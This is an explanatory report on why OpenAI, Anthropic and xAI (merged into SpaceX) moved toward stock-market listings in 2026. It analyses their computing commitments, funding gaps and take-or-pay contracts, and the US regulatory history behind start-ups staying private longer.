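# Why frontier AI developers turned to public markets in 2026

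## The three companies and the argument made in early 2026

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Until 2026, three of the best known, the American start-ups OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, raised their money privately from investors they chose. xAI went public in June 2026 as part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, and Anthropic followed in November. OpenAI prepared a listing but postponed it until at least 2027.

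The usual explanation is that AI had become too expensive for private investors to fund. Axios, an American news site, and The Economist, a British weekly, both argued this before any of the companies listed, so their reasoning can be checked against what happened next.

### How a company sells shares

A share is a part of a company's ownership. A company that needs cash can create new shares and sell them in two main ways. In a private round, it sells them to a few selected investors, such as venture-capital funds (which pool other people's money to invest in start-ups), sovereign wealth funds, or other companies. The company negotiates the price with these investors and chooses who sees its accounts, and the buyers usually cannot resell their shares freely. In an initial public offering (IPO), or listing, the company sells shares to the general public for the first time, and anyone can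 then trade them on a stock exchange.

To raise money from the public through an American IPO, a company must first file a prospectus on Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The prospectus discloses the company's accounts, its risks, who controls the votes and how the company plans to use the money. A company can file a draft confidentially and publish it only shortly before the sale. Anthropic filed its draft on 1 June 2026, according to The Economist's *Can the stockmarket swallow Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI?*, and OpenAI filed confidentially in the days before SpaceX's debut, according to The Week's *OpenAI*. SpaceX was further along. It had published its preliminary prospectus in May, The Hill reported, and it debuted on 12 June at an offer price of $135 a share, according to *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* (Cousins,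 2026).

A company gets cash from a share sale only when it sells new shares. If an employee or early investor sells existing shares, in a secondary sale or tender offer, the money goes to the seller. The same is true of everyday trading after an IPO, although a listed company can sell more new shares later.

A company's headline valuation is easy to misread. It is the price per share in the latest sale multiplied by the company's total number of shares. If a company with 900 shares sells 100 new ones at $10 each, its valuation is $10,000, though it has raised only $1,000. That figure is "post-money", meaning that it includes the cash just raised. Without that cash, the valuation is $9,000.

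In March 2026 The Economist, in *Altman, Amodei and Musk fight dirty for the biggest prize in business* (2026), put OpenAI's valuation at $840bn after a private round of $110bn. By June The Week had it at $852bn after raising $122bn. Subtracting the cash raised gives $730bn in both cases, so the higher valuation probably reflects another $12bn raised in the same round at the same price, rather than a change in what investors thought the business was worth.

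The owners of a company also could not collect its full valuation by all selling at once. In December 2025 a secondary sale of SpaceX shares implied a value of $800bn for the whole company. SpaceX received no new cash, but the new price applied to every share Musk already held, so his fortune rose from $470bn to $638bn, according to The Economist's *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic fuel mega IPO ambitions*. Investors in private rounds often get extra rights with their shares, such as first claim on the money if someone buys the company. Multiplying the price of those shares by the total number of shares can therefore overvalue the shares that lack those rights.

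### The companies at the start of February 2026

OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, was the largest of the three AI developers. It had launched ChatGPT in 2022 and took in a reported $13bn of revenue in 2025. According to The Economist's March article, ChatGPT had more than 900m weekly users, of whom only 50m paid. OpenAI hoped to get half of its 2026 sales from consumer subscriptions and advertising, and the rest from businesses and from customers who use its models directly. It was valued at $500bn at the turn of the year and at $840bn after a $110bn funding round closed in February.

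Anthropic was younger and smaller. Dario Amodei co-founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, with safety as its stated priority, and it sold mainly to businesses. It made the chatbot Claude, and its breakout product was Claude Code, a tool for software engineers. Its 2025 revenue was probably $4bn–5bn. In the two months to the end of February, its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) more than doubled to $19bn, while OpenAI's rose by a fifth to $25bn. The Economist's December column put Anthropic's valuation at roughly $180bn, and by mid-March it was $380bn. The German broadcaster DW reported that both companies relied heavily on larger partners for their computers, chiefly Microsoft for OpenAI and Amazon for Anthropic.

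xAI, Musk's AI company, was a good deal smaller as a business. It makes the chatbot Grok and was already attached to the social network X. xAI itself generated perhaps $500m in 2025, and X another $3bn or so. Work for the American government was one of its main sources of income, including a Pentagon contract worth up to $200m. Investors still backed it: *Innovations in energy and finance are further inflating the AI bubble*, an article of 15 January 2026 that appears in the digest *人工智能(AI)*, mentions a $20bn fundraising completed early that month. By the start of February, however, xAI was no longer a separate company. SpaceX had merged with it, at a combined valuation of $1.25trn. SpaceX brought reported sales of $15bn–16bn in 2025 and an operating profit, before depreciation and amortisation, of $8bn.

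The merger makes it hard to explain xAI's listing by AI costs alone. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) pointed out that anyone buying the shares would mostly be buying a space company. SpaceX was also already sounding out bankers about an IPO in December 2025, when xAI was still separate. The Economist's column that month attributed the plan to the cost of Starship, SpaceX's giant reusable rocket, and did not mention xAI. The cost of training Grok may have made the listing bigger or more urgent, but it seems unlikely to have been the original reason.

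### What Axios and The Economist argued

The Economist's column is the older of the two pieces, though it could be mistaken for one written in early 2026. The latest event it mentions is the SpaceX share sale of 15 December 2025, and it dates the first reports of Anthropic's plans to "earlier this month". By 22 December, *That Time I Tried to Buy a Share of OpenAI* (Somerset Webb, 2025) listed reported plans for all three companies: more than $30bn for SpaceX, an early-2026 listing for Anthropic, and a $1trn valuation for OpenAI in the second half of that year.

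None of the three companies had struggled to find private backers, and together they had raised nearly $120bn. The Economist argued that they were turning to the stock market because their needs were still growing while the supply of private money had stopped growing. OpenAI alone spoke of spending perhaps $1.4trn on computing. The assets that private funds manage worldwide grew by 10% a year between 2012 and 2021, then levelled off at just over $20trn. The pension funds and other institutions that invest in those funds wanted some of their money back before they committed more.

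Relying on a few investors added to the problem. OpenAI's latest round, at $40bn, was larger than any IPO in history, but each of its few investors had to make a very large bet on one company. The world's listed shares were worth about $130trn and were spread among far more investors.

But public investors would be harder to please. OpenAI was heading for a loss of around $12bn in 2025 on revenue of about the same size, and it reportedly expected to burn another $115bn before turning a profit in 2030. The Economist cited Uber, the ride-hailing company, which listed at a loss in 2019 and whose shares took four years to trade reliably above their IPO price. The column ended with the resulting dilemma for AI companies, which could either stay private and risk running short of capital or list and risk investors' impatience over profits.

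The argument is reasonable, but its central comparison is weaker than it looks. The $20trn and $130trn figures both measure the value of existing assets, while a company that needs funding cares about how much new cash investors have available for new shares in a given year. By the column's own numbers, the largest sum any company had raised at once had also come from private markets.

Axios published its piece on 5 February 2026, just after the SpaceX merger. It cited competition as well as cost, arguing that the AI race had become so expensive and crowded that even the strongest companies "are being pushed toward public markets". There, it said, they would have to disclose their strategies and risks, and the public would find out whether "breakneck spending" could survive scrutiny. Axios also called the industry's funding circular because rivals are also one another's customers, suppliers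 and investors. It did not estimate how much more money private investors could have provided.

The Economist made the strongest version of the argument in mid-March, in an article headlined "Caps out, knives out". It said that none of the three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, was close to breaking even, and that OpenAI had forecast $660bn of infrastructure investment by 2030, with no free cash flow (cash left over after investment) until then. Alphabet, Google's owner, could pay for its AI out of a net profit of $132bn, but the three companies had no such profits and so had "little choice but to turn to public markets" if they wanted to keep competing.

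The Economist's claim grew stronger over three months, from saying in December that the companies "may think they have no choice" to saying in March that they had little choice. Between those dates OpenAI closed a $110bn private round, nearly three times the size of the one that had seemed remarkable in December. That doesn't refute the claim, since a very large round can also be close to the last one available, but it is odd evidence for a shortage of private money. The same article also gives a different reason for hurrying. No company would want to go last if the combined offerings were going to strain the market.

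Commentators disagreed about how much pressure the companies were under to go public. David Foster, a finance professor at the University of San Diego, told The Hill in May that as private companies "they just don't have the resources" to keep up. City AM's *OpenAI, SpaceX, Anthropic*, an early-2026 survey of likely listings, reported that executives kept insisting they were in no rush and described many of them as probably sincere.

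### Three claims to test

The argument bundles together three claims, and any of them could be wrong while the others hold.

**The companies needed more money than private sources would supply.** A listing does not prove this. A company may go public because public investors offer a better price or because its employees want to sell, even when private money is still available. Marketplace's *Why have IPOs gotten so huge?* (2026) even attributes the size of IPOs to private capital being so easy to get that companies wait longer to list and are enormous by the time they do. Better evidence would be private rounds that shrink, fail or come with worse terms. OpenAI is the most useful case because it stayed private, and there are signs of strain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by December the company had cut the target for its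 latest round from $30bn to no more than $20bn after investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

**Public markets could supply the money.** Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist whom The Economist cited in March, calculated that if each company sold the typical 15% of its shares, the total would roughly match everything raised in American IPOs over the past decade. At the prices then under discussion (about $1trn for OpenAI, $500bn for Anthropic and $1.5trn for SpaceX), that would be about $450bn. But companies can sell less. SpaceX was reportedly seeking $75bn at a value of $1.75trn, or about 4% of its shares, according to *The plan to make IPOs great again* (2026). A smaller sale is easier for the market to absorb but raises less money. SpaceX's $75bn would be little more than a tenth of what OpenAI alone planned to invest by 2030.

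**Public scrutiny would test the spending.** This holds only if a prospectus tells investors something new about the spending and they can act on it by selling, voting, or refusing to buy. Axios saw scrutiny as a test that sound plans might pass, while The Economist worried that impatient investors could punish a company for building a data centre that would have paid for itself in ten years. A falling share price would be consistent with either view. Meanwhile, the SEC was drafting a proposal that would reduce disclosure by letting listed companies report twice a year instead of every quarter.

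### Main events of 2026

- **Early January:** xAI completes a $20bn private fundraising.
- **Early February:** SpaceX and xAI merge, at a combined valuation of $1.25trn.
- **5 February:** Axios argues that cost and competition are pushing the AI companies towards public markets.
- **February:** OpenAI concludes a $110bn private round.
- **Mid-March:** The Economist concludes that the companies have "little choice" but to list.
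- **May:** SpaceX makes its preliminary prospectus public.
- **1 June:** Anthropic files a draft prospectus.
- **Early June:** OpenAI files confidentially for an IPO.
- **12 June:** SpaceX, now including xAI, begins trading on the Nasdaq exchange.
- **Mid-September:** Altman calls it an "ill-advised moment to go public", reports Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.
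- **19 November:** Anthropic goes public.
- **1 December:** EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

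## What the computing costs and when it must be paid for

Whether private investors could have kept funding the AI developers depends on how much money the companies needed and by when. The headline totals don't show this. OpenAI's $1.4trn was a plan, while the $518bn in a draft of Anthropic's prospectus was mostly under contract, and both covered many years in which the companies also expected large revenues from customers.

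### What the money buys

The AI industry calls the chips, data centres and electricity behind a model "compute". Training a new model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and developers also use compute to run the smaller experiments that guide the training. They need more to serve customers, since every chatbot answer takes some computing.

A developer earns money from serving customers at about the same time as it incurs the computing costs. Training costs, however, come months before the new model earns anything, and the developer may never recover them if the model turns out worse than a rival's.

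Judging by its accounts, Anthropic probably spent most of its compute and infrastructure money in the first half of 2026 on training and research. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, from the trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), reports a total compute and infrastructure bill of $8.9bn for those six months. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the cost of serving customers over the same period as $2.4bn.

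Companies measure large data centres by the electricity they can draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, estimated that a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50bn–60bn, of which about $35bn would go to Nvidia. That autumn Sam Altman described OpenAI's $1.4trn plan as covering about 30 gigawatts, or about $47bn per gigawatt. Neither man was neutral, and estimates vary with the type of chip and whether they include running costs. But the two figures are close, and Huang's suggests that more than half of the money buys chips, which a developer will want to replace within several years.

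22V Research (2026) estimated from Anthropic's announcements that its capacity would grow from two gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. At $50bn a gigawatt, the extra 28 would cost $1.4trn to build. Anthropic's signed contracts cover far less than that before 2030. Some of the announced capacity is a maximum. A funding announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, described the Amazon deal as "up to" five gigawatts. A tenant also pays only for the years in its contract, while per-gigawatt estimates cover the whole cost of construction.

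### Why companies commit before they know the demand

A data centre needs land, a building and a power supply before anyone can install a chip. Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub, and it reserves buildings earlier than chips so it can choose the hardware later. Power requires the longest commitment, because a company that builds a gas plant for one customer wants that customer to agree to pay for a long time. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre agreements run for 20 years, with prices that rise annually and no cap on the fuel costs that suppliers can pass on.

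Smaller deals also have long lead times. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, traces, among other deals, a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. The owner, TeraWulf, had signed the lease by July 2026 and will deliver the capacity across 2027 and 2028.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the resulting dilemma in December 2025. If the company reserves too little capacity, it may lose customers to competitors, and if it reserves too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that he chose to plan around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile. This means Anthropic tries to sign only for capacity it could afford even if growth were lower than in about nine-tenths of the outcomes it thinks possible.

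Anthropic's fixed or minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6bn at the end of 2025 to about $265.6bn six months later. Its cautious forecast may have risen with its revenue, which in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier. Anthropic also told investors that it had underestimated its compute needs in the past and that customers wanted more than it could supply, which gave it a reason to commit to more.

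### How to measure the need for outside money

A company's computing bill is not the amount it needs from investors, because customers pay part of the bill. The useful measure is the funding gap:

**Funding gap = the largest cumulative shortfall (cash paid minus cash received, up to any date) − opening cash**

If the result is negative, the gap is zero. Money from investors and lenders doesn't count as cash received, because the calculation measures how much of that money the company needs.

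A hypothetical company starts with $20bn. Over three years it pays out $60bn, $80bn and $100bn, and receives $30bn, $70bn and $130bn. Its cumulative shortfall is $30bn after one year, $40bn after two and $10bn after three. It therefore needs $20bn from outside to cover the $40bn peak, and without outside money it would run out during the first year. This need isn't visible in the three-year totals, which show a shortfall of only $10bn, half of what the company had at the start.

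This is why the dates in a computing contract matter as much as the total, and why it matters whether a developer rents or builds its compute.

### Anthropic rents

Anthropic spent $482m on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4bn of leases that had not yet started. Capital expenditure, the usual measure of investment in the AI boom, therefore leaves out almost all of its commitments.

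Anthropic expected to spend at least $518bn with six partners over about a decade, according to the confidential draft of its prospectus, which Reuters saw in September. KSL published the breakdown in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

| Partner | Amount | Anthropic's obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1bn, April 2026 to July 2033 | Pay the minimum regardless of use |
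| Amazon | $110bn, May 2026 to April 2036 | Pay the minimum regardless of use |
| Microsoft | $31.4bn, November 2026 to May 2033 | Pay the minimum regardless of use |
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | $161.2bn | Largely non-cancellable, except after a default |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Up to $84.5bn, through 2029 | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |
| AMD | Over $20bn | Expected value of the capacity AMD will supply |

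Anthropic's commitments to Google ($111.1bn), Amazon ($110bn) and Microsoft ($31.4bn), together with the Broadcom leases ($161.2bn), add up to $413.7bn, or 79.9% of the $518bn total. That matches Anthropic's statement that about 80% of the total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Broadcom designs chips and also offers Anthropic credit towards the rent.

A contract with such a minimum is a take-or-pay commitment, meaning the buyer must pay whether or not it uses the service. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote. If it had bought only $80bn of computing from Google by July 2033, it would owe the other $31.1bn without getting any computing for it, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explained that Anthropic can leave the three cloud agreements only if the supplier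 seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. It can also drop any part of the Microsoft capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. A take-or-pay clause protects the supplier if a customer changes its mind but, as Zinner pointed out, is much less useful if the customer has run out of money.

Renting helps with the timing of payments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the cloud companies are paid as they deliver working capacity. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to pay for a data centre while it is being built. If the data centre is late, the bill is generally late too, but in the meantime Anthropic has to serve fewer customers or pay extra to rent capacity elsewhere.

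Some of that extra rent goes to SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed a series of deals to use SpaceX's Nvidia chips (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The maximum cost of these deals had risen to $120.5bn by the time Anthropic published its prospectus in October. Anthropic expected SpaceX to finish delivering the capacity in December, which would bring the rent to about $3.1bn a month.

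Either company can cancel the agreements on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end, in January and March 2027. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that Anthropic could leave both by the end of May. Even at the full monthly rate, it would then have paid SpaceX no more than about $19bn from December onwards, less than a sixth of the headline figure. If it stays, the rent comes to $37bn a year, which makes Anthropic's most flexible large contract also its most expensive to keep. Sean estimated the combined minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft at about $34bn a year, spreading each evenly over its contract.

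The $518bn figure was soon out of date. Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4bn on 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*) and raised the total to $900.9bn on 10 November. Its minimum commitments rose to $121.3bn with Google and $44.9bn with Microsoft, and the SpaceX ceiling also rose, but these changes account for only about $60bn of the increase. The rest comes partly from agreements that Anthropic signed or amended after June, which added about $245bn of minimum obligations, and partly from counting commitments through 2045 instead of stopping after a decade.

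About $213.8bn of the larger total, $895.4bn, is less firm because it belongs to arrangements that a party can terminate or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build. Anthropic also left out an estimated $150bn–175bn of payments because the contracts have no fixed value, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

### SpaceX builds

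SpaceX buys its own chips and builds its own data centres. AI accounted for $12.7bn (61%) of its $20.7bn capital expenditure in 2025, and $7.7bn (76%) of $10.1bn in the first quarter of 2026.

In a single quarter, SpaceX invested almost as much in AI as its rocket and satellite business made in operating profit in all of 2025, which was $8bn. AI still looks unlikely to have been the original reason for the IPO, but these figures make it a convincing reason to raise more money and to raise it sooner.

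An owner pays for a data centre before it earns anything, so its cash shortfall comes sooner, but it can then rent out the capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX received $5.03bn, 34.5% of its revenue, from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic. Rent on that scale would cover a good part of SpaceX's AI investment. But the contract's notice period makes it easy for Anthropic to leave, so SpaceX could lose the income within months and still own the chips.

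### OpenAI's two forecasts

OpenAI depends heavily on partners to build and finance its data centres. The best-known project is Stargate, a $500bn plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. Because so much of the spending passes through other companies' accounts, it is hard to tell from any OpenAI total how much of its own cash OpenAI will spend.

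The $1.4trn and $660bn figures cover different periods, so comparing them directly overstates the cut in OpenAI's planned spending. Altman described the $1.4trn as commitments over about eight years, which averages $175bn a year. The $660bn forecast that The Economist cited in March 2026 ran only to 2030. Spread over the five years from 2026, that is $132bn a year, about a quarter less. If OpenAI always meant to spend most of the $1.4trn after 2030, it may not have cut its plan at all.

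Even $132bn a year was about five times OpenAI's annualised revenue of $25bn in February 2026. But OpenAI expected its revenue to pay for much of the $660bn, so the figure to compare with what private investors could provide is its expected cash burn of $115bn, which is the cumulative shortfall in the formula. OpenAI's private round in early 2026 raised slightly more than that, $122bn. The burn forecast was made a few months before the round, and OpenAI's actual need may well have grown since, but private investors were clearly able to provide money on the scale of the forecast shortfall.

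### What a yearly average hides

Spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic's $518bn in computing commitments comes to about $52bn a year. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3bn, or $32.6bn at a yearly pace. By this estimate, the company had committed to spending about $19bn a year more than it was taking in, even before payroll, and the case for outside funding looks very strong.

The comparison held for about three months. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $17.0bn, a yearly pace of $68bn, and the supposed shortfall had become a surplus. By then the commitments had grown as well, and they were far from even. According to EconoTimes, $70.7bn of the $900.9bn fell due in the 12 months after September 2026, and Anthropic expected to incur $451.6bn before the end of 2030. Almost all the rest came between 2031 and 2045. In yearly terms:

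- **October 2026 to September 2027:** $71bn
- **October 2027 to December 2030:** about $117bn a year
- **2031 to 2045:** about $30bn a year

Averaged over the whole period, the bill is about $47bn a year. That is less than the $52bn a year from the much smaller September total because the period has roughly doubled. The low figure for the 2030s is also a poor forecast. Anthropic's Broadcom equipment leases last five years and some of its power contracts last 20, so if it is still competing in 2035, it will presumably be paying for newer chips under contracts it hasn't signed yet.

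At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $131.9bn of cash and short-term investments. Its costs other than compute were running at about $23bn a year, excluding a $2.0bn non-cash charge for donation matching. If revenue had stayed at its third-quarter level and the compute payments due in each period had been spread evenly, Anthropic's spending would have exceeded its revenue by about $26bn in the first year and about $72bn in each year after that. Its existing cash would have lasted until early 2029, and it would have needed roughly $128bn of new funding by the end of 2030.

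That assumption is pessimistic for a company whose revenue had just risen by 47% in a quarter. If revenue instead averaged about $98bn a year until the end of 2030, 44% above the third-quarter pace, the cash Anthropic already held would have been just about enough. The estimate is rough because it treats revenue as cash, counts conditional contracts that may never take effect, and leaves out future contracts and any growth in the company's other costs.

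On these numbers, Anthropic didn't need the proceeds of its November IPO to pay the next year's computing bill. The money was more useful as protection for 2028 to 2030, or as backing for contracts it had yet to sign. Anthropic had built up its existing cash before it went public. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the company ended 2025 with only $20.3bn. Much of what it added over the next nine months came from private share sales.

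### If demand grows slower or faster than planned

Reserving capacity in advance makes a company's finances more sensitive to demand. Compute cost Anthropic $7.33bn in 2025, three times as much as in 2024 and 160% of its revenue, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. In the first half of 2026 the share fell to 55%, which Anthropic attributed to revenue growing faster than the cost of the capacity it had reserved. When sales disappoint, compute takes up a larger share of revenue than expected, because the minimum payments are fixed.

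Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reported that in June Anthropic had about $10.8bn of contracted revenue still to come, far less than the $70.7bn it owed suppliers over the year from September. Anthropic has tried to narrow the gap by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

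Revenue can also fall short of expectations while usage is growing quickly. Compute cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter. If it had sold the same amount of computing at prices 20% lower, the figure would have been 73 cents. A price war with OpenAI or Google could therefore widen the gap even if Anthropic kept all its customers.

Cape Fear Advisors projected that Anthropic's revenue for the four quarters after September 2026 would be $81.7bn if growth slowed and $193.6bn if it kept up the third quarter's pace. After the $70.7bn of commitments and $23bn of other costs, Anthropic would have a shortfall of about $12bn in the first case and a surplus of about $100bn in the second. It could have covered the $12bn easily. A longer slowdown would be more dangerous, because the average yearly bill rises to $117bn from October 2027. Anthropic's best response would probably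 be to end the SpaceX agreements, which Cape Fear Advisors expected it to do first.

Fast growth may not close the gap. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by 47%, but its compute costs rose by 77%. The company ran short of reserved capacity, so it rented $5.0bn of compute under short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than under its multi-year contracts. This was one of the two main reasons it went from an operating profit to an operating loss, despite having its highest quarterly sales yet.

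The three-year example shows how large the effect can be. The company again starts with $20bn, and all amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Case | Received each year | Paid each year | Largest shortfall | Funding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand as planned | 30, 70, 130 | 60, 80, 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Slower demand | 30, 50, 80 | 60, 80, 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Faster demand, same capacity | 40, 100, 180 | 60, 80, 100 | 20 | 0 |
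| Faster demand, more capacity | 40, 100, 180 | 80, 140, 200 | 100 | 80 |

In the last case, the company responds to strong demand by paying for extra capacity that won't earn anything until after the third year. It ends up needing more outside money than the company whose customers never came, but it does so by choice, and investors will be much happier to provide the money. Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 looks more like this than like any of the other cases, since it signed hundreds of billions of dollars of new contracts while its revenue was growing faster than ever. This complicates the idea that the cost of AI pushed developers towards the stock market, because developers partly chose that cost, and how much they were willing to sign for probably depended on how much they thought they could raise.

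## How the largest start-ups came to stay private for so long

Start-ups that needed a lot of money once had little choice but to go public. *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (Ewens and Farre-Mensa, 2018) looked at American start-ups that raised more than $150m within seven years of first taking venture capital. Among those that first took it before 1997, 83% went public within the seven years, compared with 42% of later start-ups. The paper also found that about as many start-ups passed $150m each year as before, but more of their money came from private investors. SpaceX was still private in December 2025, 23 years after it was founded.

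### Fewer listings, by larger companies

The Economist reported in December 2025 that the typical American company was going public at 16 years old, up from 12 a decade earlier. Academic figures show a smaller change. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has tracked American IPOs back to 1980, excluding the smallest offerings and shell companies. The table uses figures from his *Initial Public Offerings* (2026).

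| Year | IPOs | Median age, all companies | Median age, technology companies | Median market value, in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 677 | 8 | 7 | $263m |
| 1999 | 476 | 5 | 4 | $919m |
| 2005 | 159 | 13 | 9 | $578m |
| 2015 | 118 | 10 | 11 | $728m |
| 2025 | 90 | 12 | 12 | $1,555m |

The median company was two years older at listing in 2025 than in 2015, but a year younger than in 2005. The Economist gave no source for the four-year rise it reported, which is hard to reproduce. Vanguard, a fund manager, found in *Are companies really staying private for longer?* that the average age did not change materially between 2003 and 2024. Technology companies do list later than they used to. According to Vanguard's *Private longer, public later* (2026), their median age at listing rose from about six in the 1980s to a peak of 15 in 2022, although Ritter counted only six technology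 IPOs that year.

Age at IPO also leaves out companies that are still private, which matter most here. SpaceX, for example, had no effect on the figure until it listed in June 2026. Following start-ups from their first funding avoids this problem. According to *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs* (2020), a summary of Ewens and Farre-Mensa's research by the American economics institute NBER, 11% of start-ups first funded in 1992 were still private ten years later. For those first funded in 2006, the share was 26%.

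The same research found that 26% of the start-ups from 1994 eventually went public, compared with only 2–3% of those from 2000 onwards. Part of the fall is due to timing, because the 1994 start-ups were ready to list during the dot-com boom, while those from 2000 faced the crash.

After inflation, the median company that listed in 2025 was worth more than twice as much as the median in 2015 and nearly six times as much as in 1996. Only 24% of the technology companies that listed in 2025 were profitable, compared with 36% in 2005, so companies weren't waiting to make money before they listed.

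The number of listed American companies also fell, from 8,025 in 1996 to 4,315 in 2023, according to *Are There Too Few Publicly Listed Firms in the US?* (Doidge, Karolyi and colleagues, 2025). Most of the missing companies are small. The combined value of listed companies roughly tripled over the period, after inflation. Companies with more than 10,000 employees are now more likely to be listed than they were before 1996, and a private company as large as SpaceX was always an exception.

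### The 1996 law on raising private money

A company that raises money in a private round doesn't have to register the shares with the SEC, as it would for an IPO. Before 1996, it still had to follow the securities laws, known as blue-sky laws, of each state where an investor lived. A Californian start-up with investors in New York and Texas had to satisfy all three states. This was a serious nuisance in large rounds, though only a minor one in small rounds from local investors.

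The National Securities Markets Improvement Act, which became law in October 1996, removed the state rules for the most popular type of private sale, made under a federal provision called Rule 506. Under the rule, a company can raise an unlimited amount if it sells only to accredited investors, which are institutions and people with an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1m, excluding their home.

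The Act also allowed venture-capital and private-equity funds to grow. Previously, a fund with more than 100 investors had to register and disclose its holdings, as a mutual fund does. After 1996 it could take more investors without registering if each was a "qualified purchaser", meaning a person with at least $5m of investments or an institution with at least $25m. A separate limit of 500 investors applied until 2012. If each investor contributes $5m, a fund can raise $500m from 100 investors and almost $2.5bn from 499. Ewens and Farre-Mensa found that in 2017 venture funds with more than 100 investors averaged $450m, while the others averaged $62m.

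To test whether the law made a difference, Ewens and Farre-Mensa compared late-stage start-ups, which need large sums from many investors, with early-stage start-ups raising their first rounds. A general investment boom should help both groups, but the law should mostly help the late-stage one. After the Act, late-stage start-ups' chance of having an investor from another state rose by 4.5 percentage points relative to early-stage start-ups, and their chance of raising a round in the top quarter by size rose by 6.2 points. Funds for late-stage start-ups grew by 40% more than funds for early-stage ones.

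The increase in out-of-state investors appeared only in states that had not already tried to align their rules with other states' rules, which makes it much more likely that the law was the cause. But the effects are modest, and the comparison covers only 1994 to 1998, so it can't explain most of the fall in the listing rate from 26% to 2–3%. Ewens and Farre-Mensa seem to have become more cautious. In their 2018 draft, they called deregulation "a key driver" of the decline in IPOs, while in the published version they describe the Act as "one of a number of factors".

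### The 2012 law on counting shareholders

Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act required a private company to report like a listed one once it had more than $10m of assets and 500 shareholders on its register, even if it had never sold shares to the public. Start-ups often pay their staff partly in shares, so a successful one could reach 500 just by hiring.

At that point the company had to publish its accounts anyway, so it might as well list and raise money. Google was in this position before its 2004 IPO, when its founders told investors that the reporting deadline "accelerated our decision", the technology magazine eWeek reported. *Questioning the 500 Equity Holders Trigger*, a legal article, mentions Facebook alongside Google and argues that less prominent companies might raise less money to stay below the limit.

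The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of April 2012 raised the shareholder threshold for SEC registration to 2,000, or 500 who are not accredited investors. It also excluded people who received their shares as part of their pay from the count. The SEC's final rule, *Changes to Exchange Act Registration Requirements*, gives the details.

Suppose a company's shareholders are 300 investment funds, 400 wealthy individuals and 3,000 employees. Under the old rule, all 3,700 counted and the company had to report. Under the new rule, only the 700 funds and wealthy individuals count. All of them are accredited, so the company can add almost 1,300 more accredited investors before it reaches the limit. It can also give shares to new employees indefinitely.

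*The Once and Future Irrelevancy of Section 12(g)*, a law-review article, found that the old limit on the number of shareholders mattered for fewer than 3% of companies going public. But such a limit is most likely to affect the biggest and most successful start-ups, and a company as large as SpaceX would probably have crossed the old one long before 2026. For these few companies, the 2012 law may well have mattered more than the 1996 one.

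Congress hoped the JOBS Act would revive the IPO market, but Doidge and colleagues found that it had no lasting effect on the shortage of listed companies. This is unsurprising, since the law also made it easier for companies to stay private.

### Substitutes for a listing

Going public raised money for a company to grow and let its employees and early investors sell their shares. Companies that stayed private needed other ways to do both.

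Private funding grew and came from a wider range of investors. American start-ups at least four years old raised $1.3bn privately in 1995 and $33bn in 2015, according to the NBER. More than three-quarters of the 2015 money came from investors other than traditional venture-capital funds, such as private-equity funds, hedge funds and mutual funds. Some of these investors would once have bought shares in the same companies at their IPOs.

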